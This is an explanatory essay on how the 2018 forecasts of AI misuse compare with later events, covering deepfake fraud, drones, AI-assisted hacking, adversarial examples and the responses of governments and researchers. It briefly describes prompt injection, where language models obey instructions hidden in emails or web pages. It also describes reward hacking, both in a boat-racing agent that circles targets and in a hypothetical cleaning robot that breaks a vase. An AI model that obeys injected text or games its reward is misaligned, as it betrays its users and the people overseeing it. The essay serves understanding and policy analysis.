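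Deepfakes, videos in which software replaces one person's face with another's, also appeared in late 2017. They spread first as pornography on Reddit, which soon banned them. The 2018 misuse report mentions these videos, but its scenarios focus on fake footage of politicians. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic.

Criminals later used AI to impersonate people for fraud. In 2019 they reportedly imitated a chief executive's voice to obtain €220,000 from a British energy company. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. Sophos (2026), a company that sells security products, reports that deepfakes and other AI tools have made scams much cheaper, easier to scale and more convincing across languages. Sophos benefits when customers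 worry about such threats, so independent figures would be better evidence, but an efficient and scalable technology should have the effects it describes.

Political forgeries have had a more mixed record. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender, but it was crude and people quickly recognised it as fake. An automated call in January 2024 imitated President Biden's voice to discourage people in New Hampshire from voting in a primary. The 2018 report also warned that good forgeries would make it easier to deny real evidence. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a genuine photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was made by AI.

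### Drones

By 2018, Islamic State and Hamas had used human-piloted drones in attacks. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to let one person control many drones, and pointed out that free software for detecting faces, planning routes and coordinating groups of robots was easy to find. They also expected a period in which attack would be easier than defence, because protecting every public place with nets, lasers and radar would be too expensive.

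Drone attacks did become far more common, above all in the war in Ukraine, but cheap hardware and human pilots explain most of the increase. Autonomy came later and was limited. Radio jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone, so manufacturers added software that recognises a target and steers the last part of the flight, which is a direct military use of progress in image recognition. United Nations experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones able to attack without a connection to an operator, but the experts did not establish that any of the drones had killed someone in this mode.

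### From a hacking contest to real attacks

In August 2016 DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for programs that find and repair flaws in software without human help. Seven systems attacked one another while defending themselves. The winner, Mayhem, then competed against teams of human experts and came last. Mayhem made little use of deep learning and relied mainly on older techniques, such as trying huge numbers of inputs to see which ones made a program fail. The contest showed that automated hacking was possible, but was weak evidence that the recent gains in AI had contributed to it.

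In a survey at a 2017 security conference, 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within a year. Public evidence of serious use took much longer to appear. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to attack about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work.

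The models have since improved a great deal. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks and defence) built by Britain's AI Security Institute. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got into real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

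On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It found that attackers were combining security-testing tools with cheap AI models. These systems worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people without them, learned immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The activity was also easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier.

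This is close to the first prediction made in 2018, that existing threats would expand, but it gives less support to the prediction of new threats. A week later, however, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the most advanced models had changed the risks for all organisations.

### Inputs that fool a network

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make an image network give the wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. They called such pictures adversarial examples. To explain how a network could do well on new photographs but fail on nearly identical copies of them, they suggested that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to nearly every ordinary picture. A test set would therefore almost never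 include one.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause. Each unit in a network adds up many weighted inputs, so a large number of tiny changes can have a large combined effect. AlexNet takes in about 150,000 numbers per photograph. Suppose that a unit is connected to all of them by weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and that each number changes by 0.01, or 1% of the range from black to white. If every change pushes the sum in the same direction, it moves by

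150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15.

If the changes are random, they mostly cancel out, and the sum typically moves by only √150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.04. A network can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still fail when someone chooses the changes. On this account, networks are vulnerable because their units behave almost linearly, which is also part of why units such as ReLUs are easy to train.

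Goodfellow and colleagues also discussed how the same altered picture often fools networks with different designs and training data. An attacker may therefore not need access to the target system. Training on altered pictures helps, but neither this nor later defences have fully solved the problem.

Brundage and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that misreads a slightly altered stop sign. They added that if many machines run the same network, one attack could make them all fail at once. Researchers have since fooled sign-reading networks with stickers on real signs. But a car sees a sign from many angles and may also have a map. Justin Gilmer and colleagues at Google also pointed out in 2018 that an attacker could knock the sign over instead.

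The more common problem today is that a language model processing an email or a web page may follow instructions that an outsider has hidden there, as if they came from its user. Attackers also exploit the systems around the models. Sophos describes criminals getting into company networks through stolen login details for AI services and through poorly protected AI systems. The 2018 report's prediction that attackers would exploit weaknesses in AI has therefore held up, although the main weaknesses differ from its best-known example.

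### What came late, and what came through language models

The five years that Brundage and colleagues considered ended in early 2023. Only some of their forecasts had come true by then.

| Forecast in 2018 | By early 2023 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States automate surveillance | In use against minorities and protesters | Well established |
| Criminals imitate voices and faces | Isolated cases | Frauds worth millions, and cheaper scams |
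| Programs write convincing spear phishing | Behind human experts | Level with experts in one small experiment |
| Attackers use AI to break into computers | Little public evidence | A marked rise |
| Drones attack autonomously | Nearly all had human pilots | Some steer themselves at the end of a flight |
| Attackers exploit weaknesses in AI | Mostly demonstrations by researchers | A practical problem, mainly in language models |

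Surveillance and face-swapping came early because they could use the image networks of 2012 to 2017 almost directly. Automated phishing and hacking needed programs that could write fluently, look up information and work through a task in several steps. These abilities came with large language models, most of which use the transformer, a design published only eight months before the misuse report.

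The report's scenarios included better text generation and chatbots that win people's trust in long conversations. But its examples were mostly specialised systems, such as a network that writes posts or a program that learns to get past antivirus software. The report did not describe a single general model that could research a target, write to that person in any language and write computer code, all from instructions in ordinary English. An attacker using such a model needs much less technical knowledge than Seymour and Tully had in 2016. The report correctly forecast the direction of change in phishing and hacking, but not the technology that would bring it about.

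### Skill and motive

One objection is that serious attacks still require skill. In a 2025 assessment of threats up to 2027, the NCSC expected that in the near term only highly capable states could use AI to its full potential in advanced operations, and that most other groups would rely on commercial and free models. The attacks of late 2026 partly support this view, since the agency said the tools gave typical attackers no new capability.

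But an attacker doesn't need advanced skills to do damage when many organisations have left known weaknesses unfixed. The NCSC also expected capable free models to make it easier to build similar ones, and the tools attackers now use run on such models.

The prediction that AI will expand threats doesn't depend on many people wanting to cause serious harm, or on AI giving them a reason to. The NCSC, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), considers AI unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Suppose that 100 people in a country want to carry out a certain attack and 1% of them can. If better tools raise the share to 10%, there are ten attackers instead of one.

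Brundage and colleagues suggested that anonymity and distance might make people more willing to attack. They noted that military drone operators, who have to watch their targets, often develop post-traumatic stress, and inferred that people using a machine that acts on its own would avoid this distress. This is one of the weaker steps in their argument, because evidence that watching a killing from far away can be traumatic doesn't show that people who see nothing would attack more often.

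### Defenders have AI too

Defenders can use the same technology, and in 2018 they used it far more than attackers did, for example in spam filters and malware detection. Heiding and colleagues found that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a filter that wrongly blocked 15% of legitimate mail would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on them. An office that receives thousands of messages a day would need a much lower rate than that.

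Software makers have benefited too. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, a widely used free operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. In early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks on such flaws.

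Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, nevertheless expects attackers to gain more than defenders, at least in the short term. As Martin reports, Chismon argues that an attacking program gets a clear signal when it has succeeded, which suits automation, while a defender often can't tell whether an action has worked. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, but a faulty defensive change can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it.

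A simple calculation shows how the two sides can offset each other. Suppose that a company has three independent layers of defence and each stops 90% of attacks, so one attack in 1,000 gets through. The chance that at least one of n attacks succeeds is

1 − 0.999^n.

This chance is about 10% for 100 attacks and 63% for 1,000. A fourth layer of the same quality would reduce the chance for 1,000 attacks to about 10%, enough to offset the tenfold increase in attacks. Real layers are seldom independent, though, because one stolen password may get an attacker past several.

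Brundage and colleagues expected governments and large companies to get new defences first, while individuals, small businesses and poorer countries would depend on protection built into the products they use. They also thought it would be much harder to protect people from manipulation than computers from hacking. A software update that fixes a flaw on millions of machines can't stop an employee from trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

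## How did governments and AI researchers respond?

By the time Brundage and colleagues published their warning in February 2018, AI researchers had written two widely signed open letters, the United States had issued three reports and started a military programme, and China had adopted a national plan. The order of these events matters because some sceptics think publicity, above all from AlphaGo's matches, drew more attention to AI than the systems' abilities did.

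### The White House reports

The US government set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI in May 2016. After five public workshops and 161 written comments, the National Science and Technology Council published the subcommittee's report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), that October. The officials cited the fall in ImageNet error rates between 2011 and 2015 as evidence of rapid progress, and wrote that the pace had surprised experts.

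The officials distinguished these gains from general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across all mental tasks. They agreed with what they called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. But in a footnote, they reported that expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries in the future, which is too wide a range to call a consensus.

They also argued that worries about superintelligent machines should have little influence on current policy, because the right measures were almost the same whether or not the worries were justified. They said the government should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and pay for research on the longer-term ones. This is a good argument for work that helps in either case, such as making systems more reliable, but it is weaker for decisions that depend on timing. If general AI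 were 15 years away instead of 60, a government would need to train inspectors and negotiate with other countries much sooner.

The council published a research plan at the same time. In December, another White House report examined how automation affects jobs and called for "aggressive policy action" to spread the benefits.

### Military analysts and drone video

*Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan at Harvard, appeared the following July. The director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, had requested it. Their technical evidence was mainly the general pace of machine learning, which they said had advanced much faster over five years than people had expected. For the rest of their case, they compared AI with nuclear weapons, aircraft, computer hacking and biotechnology, asking how destructive, expensive and hard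 to monitor each was. They concluded that AI could change the balance of military power as much as these had. The comparison is useful for choosing policies, but it can't show that AI will matter as much as nuclear weapons did. Allen later co-wrote the 2018 misuse report.

The Pentagon's drones were already recording far more video than its analysts could watch. On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, created a team called Project Maven to automate part of the analysis, starting with the campaign against Islamic State. His order, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017), refers to "numerous studies" but not to any particular technical result.

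According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Maven's chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, called commercial computer vision "stunning" and credited university researchers and $36 billion of industry investment in one year. The team planned to recognise 38 kinds of object and hoped each analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. It used much the same method as the ImageNet winners, applied to the military's own labelled pictures. Of all the government responses, Maven is therefore the most clearly linked to the gains in image recognition.

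The Maven team had six members at first, but its software was soon in use against Islamic State, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Cukor had said that AI would not select targets in combat "any time soon". In February 2024 a US official said that Maven's software had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people checked its suggestions.

In 2018 several thousand Google employees protested the company's work on Maven, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It also promised not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025.

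### Did AlphaGo prompt China's plan?

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its national AI plan on 20 July 2017 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The plan aimed for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also called for the core AI industry to reach 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 1 trillion by 2030. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, calculated that the industry would have to grow tenfold in three years to meet the 2020 target. Meeting the 2030 target would then require only a further 6.7-fold increase over ten years, or about 21% a year.

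The plan's opening survey of the field mentions deep learning but no particular experiment. It describes China as a leader in speech and image recognition, but also says the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and advanced chips.

Many writers have nevertheless traced the plan to AlphaGo. Most of the direct evidence comes from one *New York Times* article, in which two unnamed professors who had advised the government said that the Go defeats had played a role. Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI* repeated their account within days, and Ding cites the same article for their description of the Lee Sedol match as a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor, later used the phrase for Ke Jie's defeat. The two professors were well placed to know, but repeating their account adds no evidence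 for it.

The dates allow a check:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2015 | "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan, puts information technology first among ten priorities |
| July 2015 | The State Council issues its "Internet Plus" guideline, which includes AI |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| July 2016 | China announces 15 research "megaprojects", none of them on AI |
| September 2016 | An expert committee meets to plan an AI strategy to 2030 |
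| February 2017 | AI becomes the sixteenth megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | China publishes its national AI plan |

China had AI policies before AlphaGo became famous. *Artificial Intelligence, Law and National Security* describes the 2017 plan as building on "Made in China 2025". A three-year AI plan issued in 2016, *“互联网+”人工智能三年行动实施方案*, describes its purpose as carrying out a 2015 guideline. It already included large collections of training data and computer clusters for deep learning. In March 2015, Robin Li, the head of Baidu, also urged the government to fund a national AI project called China Brain.

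Ke Jie's defeat came too late to have started the new strategy. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) reports that the committee met on 1 September 2016, more than eight months before the match. The committee also met before the White House report came out, so that report can't have started the process either, though it may have influenced the final plan.

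The timing fits Lee Sedol's defeat better. AI was missing from the megaprojects announced four months after the match, but planning for the 2030 strategy was under way within another two months. But Pan Yunhe, who later headed the strategy's advisory committee, mentions AlphaGo's victory in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) only as one of several things that raised expectations. He argues mainly from the spread of sensors and online data, and from the needs of cities, hospitals and factories. In his view, social demand always drives AI more strongly than research does.

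Bureaucratic interests also influenced China's AI plan. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI*, describe it as a product of the country's tradition of central planning and think it helped the science ministry stay relevant as its influence declined. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* says the ministry led the work because it had run earlier AI-related research programmes. AlphaGo probably made an existing policy more urgent and more ambitious.

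The evidence that the match impressed China's armed forces is firmer. *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), which Allen wrote for the American think tank CNAS after four trips to China, quotes a publication from the military's joint command centre. That publication, which appeared several months after Lee Sedol's defeat, argued that AlphaGo had shown AI's potential for command and decision-making in combat. However, commanders lack the complete information and exact rules that a Go program has.

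### Autonomous weapons

The debate over weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves began before advances in deep learning had much influence on it. In November 2012 the Pentagon issued rules requiring human judgement over the use of force, and Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Countries held their first UN meeting on the subject in May 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers.

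In July 2015, AI researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Thousands of AI researchers eventually signed it. The letter warned that such weapons, including small armed helicopters that search for and kill people who fit a description, would be feasible within years, not decades. Unlike nuclear weapons, they would need no rare materials, so the signatories expected mass production and sales to terrorists and dictators once any major power began an arms race.

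Opponents of a ban answer that automation can make attacks more precise. The National Science and Technology Council wrote in 2016 that the United States had used some autonomy in weapons for decades, and that this had made military operations safer and more humane. A ban would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one. A scholar at a Chinese military think tank told Allen that AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor. These features, which led the letter's signatories to see the weapons as dangerous, also make a ban hard to enforce.

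In April 2018 China told the UN that it supported a ban on autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the think tank CNAS called such a ban unnecessary and useless. Among other conditions, the ban would cover a weapon only if nobody could stop it once it had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, and China could keep developing others.

The UN talks became more formal in 2017, and in 2019 the participants agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. But the principles are not binding, and the treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Supporters of a binding treaty therefore also turned to the General Assembly, which decides by majority. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, and in 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against a similar resolution.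 The UN secretary-general had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, and the Geneva negotiators had until their review conference in November 2026 to propose the elements of one. At the start of that year, the military powers still disagreed about whether binding rules were needed.

### Researchers turn to safety

In January 2015, researchers published a letter on making AI reliable and beneficial. They cited successes in speech recognition, image classification, translation, question answering, walking robots and self-driving vehicles, and argued that research should also aim to ensure that AI systems do what people want. An accompanying paper listed research topics in computer science, law and economics. Elon Musk gave $10 million for this research, and the first grants went to 37 projects that summer.

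In December 2015, OpenAI's founders announced a non-profit laboratory that would share its research widely. To explain why, they cited results in image recognition, translation and speech, and wrote that human-level AI could do great good or great damage.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities, made the subject easier for ordinary machine learning researchers to work on. The team cited progress in vision, video games, self-driving vehicles and Go, and described five ways in which a system could cause accidents:

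- It damages something that its reward leaves out.
- It finds a way to collect the reward without doing the job.
- It behaves badly when people can check only a small part of its work.
- It tries something dangerous while learning.
- It meets conditions that differ from those in training.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns 10 points for reaching a spill and loses 1 point per step. Going around a vase takes 6 steps and earns 4 points, while going through it takes 4 steps and earns 6, so training favours breaking the vase. A penalty of more than 2 points for a broken vase would fix this case, but nobody can list everything in a house that a robot should leave alone.

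OpenAI soon found a real example of a system exploiting its reward. It trained a program on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to drive in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

In January 2017 researchers, executives and scholars met at Asilomar in California and drew up 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of the participants supported. The principles include avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons and having rival teams cooperate so that competition doesn't weaken safety. More than a thousand AI researchers signed them, but nobody had the power to enforce them. The principles had some influence abroad. Ding describes a book in which the research institute of Tencent, a Chinese internet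 company, discusses them in detail and calls for strong regulation, though other leading figures in Chinese AI dismissed such calls.

### What researchers expected

In the spring of 2016, shortly after Lee Sedol's defeat, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. Among other things, they asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They published the results as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

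Each researcher gave three estimates, such as a 10% chance within 10 years or a 50% chance within 40. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves, so an average of 50% could combine one researcher's 80% with another's 20%. The average reached 50% after 45 years, in 2061. For researchers from Asia it reached 50% after 30 years, and for those from North America after 74.

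Grace's team asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their average forecast reached a 50% chance after 122 years, 77 years later than the forecast for every task. A machine that can do every task can also do every job, so the two forecasts should be close. The gap shows that many respondents had no settled view and that the wording of the question strongly affected their answers. Brundage and colleagues reported that most researchers expected AI to outperform people at all tasks within 50 years, but did not mention the much later forecast for occupations.

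| Survey | Respondents | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first date barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, so a different mix of respondents may explain part of the change. But ChatGPT was also released between the last two surveys, and it let researchers see how general the new systems had become.

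About half of the machine learning experts surveyed in 2016 wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. That share rose to about 70% in the next survey and was about the same in the one after. The median respondent in 2016 put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey, and experts in machine learning have no special record of forecasting its social effects.

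### Publish or hold back?

The openness that had helped the field grow also gave attackers free tools. Brundage and colleagues proposed that researchers in areas of special concern assess the risks before publishing and decide how much to release. For example, researchers might describe a method but withhold the code or the trained network. Brundage and colleagues also suggested central access, in which customers send requests to a system on the developer's computers and the developer can refuse harmful ones. They presented these as ideas for further study.

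OpenAI, some of whose staff had helped write the report, tried such an approach when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019. GPT-2 was a transformer with 1.5 billion weights, trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It could continue a prompt with several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so at first it released only a version less than a tenth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full one in November.

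Many researchers objected. Some said that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get publicity. Others pointed out that without the model, academics couldn't check the results or develop ways to detect its text, while a well-funded attacker could build a copy. Two graduates of Brown University confirmed this last point in August 2019 by releasing their own model of the same size, which they said had cost about $50,000 in computing.

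When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. It also reported a study in which people rated the credibility of generated articles at 6.91 out of 10 for the full model and 6.72 for the next largest, so holding back the full model had prevented little. This supports the critics' view that GPT-2 was not very dangerous. It is weaker evidence on whether a staged release is sensible, because OpenAI couldn't have known the result in advance and other researchers had to wait only nine months.

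Since GPT-3 in 2020, companies have usually run the strongest American models themselves and given users access online. This also helps them make money, since they can charge for each request. Companies have also become more secretive. In 2023 OpenAI gave no details of GPT-4's size, training data or computing power, citing competition and safety. Companies now usually publish safety test results when they release a major model. Since August 2025, the European Union has required makers of the most capable general models to assess the risks those models pose.

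Other developers, including Meta and several Chinese companies, have released the weights of strong models for anyone to download. Such a release can't be undone, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Before OpenAI released two such models in August 2025, it trained one of them to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, to see what an attacker could achieve. This testing is close to what the 2018 report proposed, though companies mostly apply it to finished models and rarely to research papers.

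### Did attention follow publicity?

Sceptics can point to the heavy news coverage. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, observed in 2018 that there had been many popular articles on AI but much less systematic academic work on its consequences for national security. Sceptics can also point to the preface of Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), which lists statements made in quick succession by American, Chinese and Russian leaders between October 2016 and September 2017, when AlphaGo was at its most famous.

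The dates fit this view better for governments than for researchers. Both open letters and the founding of OpenAI came before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol and before two of the three cited results in speech, images and translation. They did follow widely publicized warnings about AI from Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking in late 2014, but by then deep networks already dominated speech recognition and the ImageNet contest. Companies had responded faster, within months of AlexNet's win.

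The US government set up its AI subcommittee nearly four years after AlexNet's win, but only two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. That looks like a reaction to the match, though officials had been studying big data since 2014 and used ImageNet as their evidence. The sceptics' explanation, that governments were responding to publicity, doesn't fit Project Maven well, because the Pentagon chose a task for which image recognition had become useful. AlphaGo's win was also a real advance, so a government that reacted to it was responding to both capability and publicity.

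Governments paid less attention to advances that drew little publicity. The transformer appeared in June 2017, between the start of Project Maven and the release of China's national AI plan, and governments showed no visible interest in it. GPT-3 was available to outside developers from 2020, but most governments treated language models as urgent only after ChatGPT attracted millions of users in late 2022. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety a year later.
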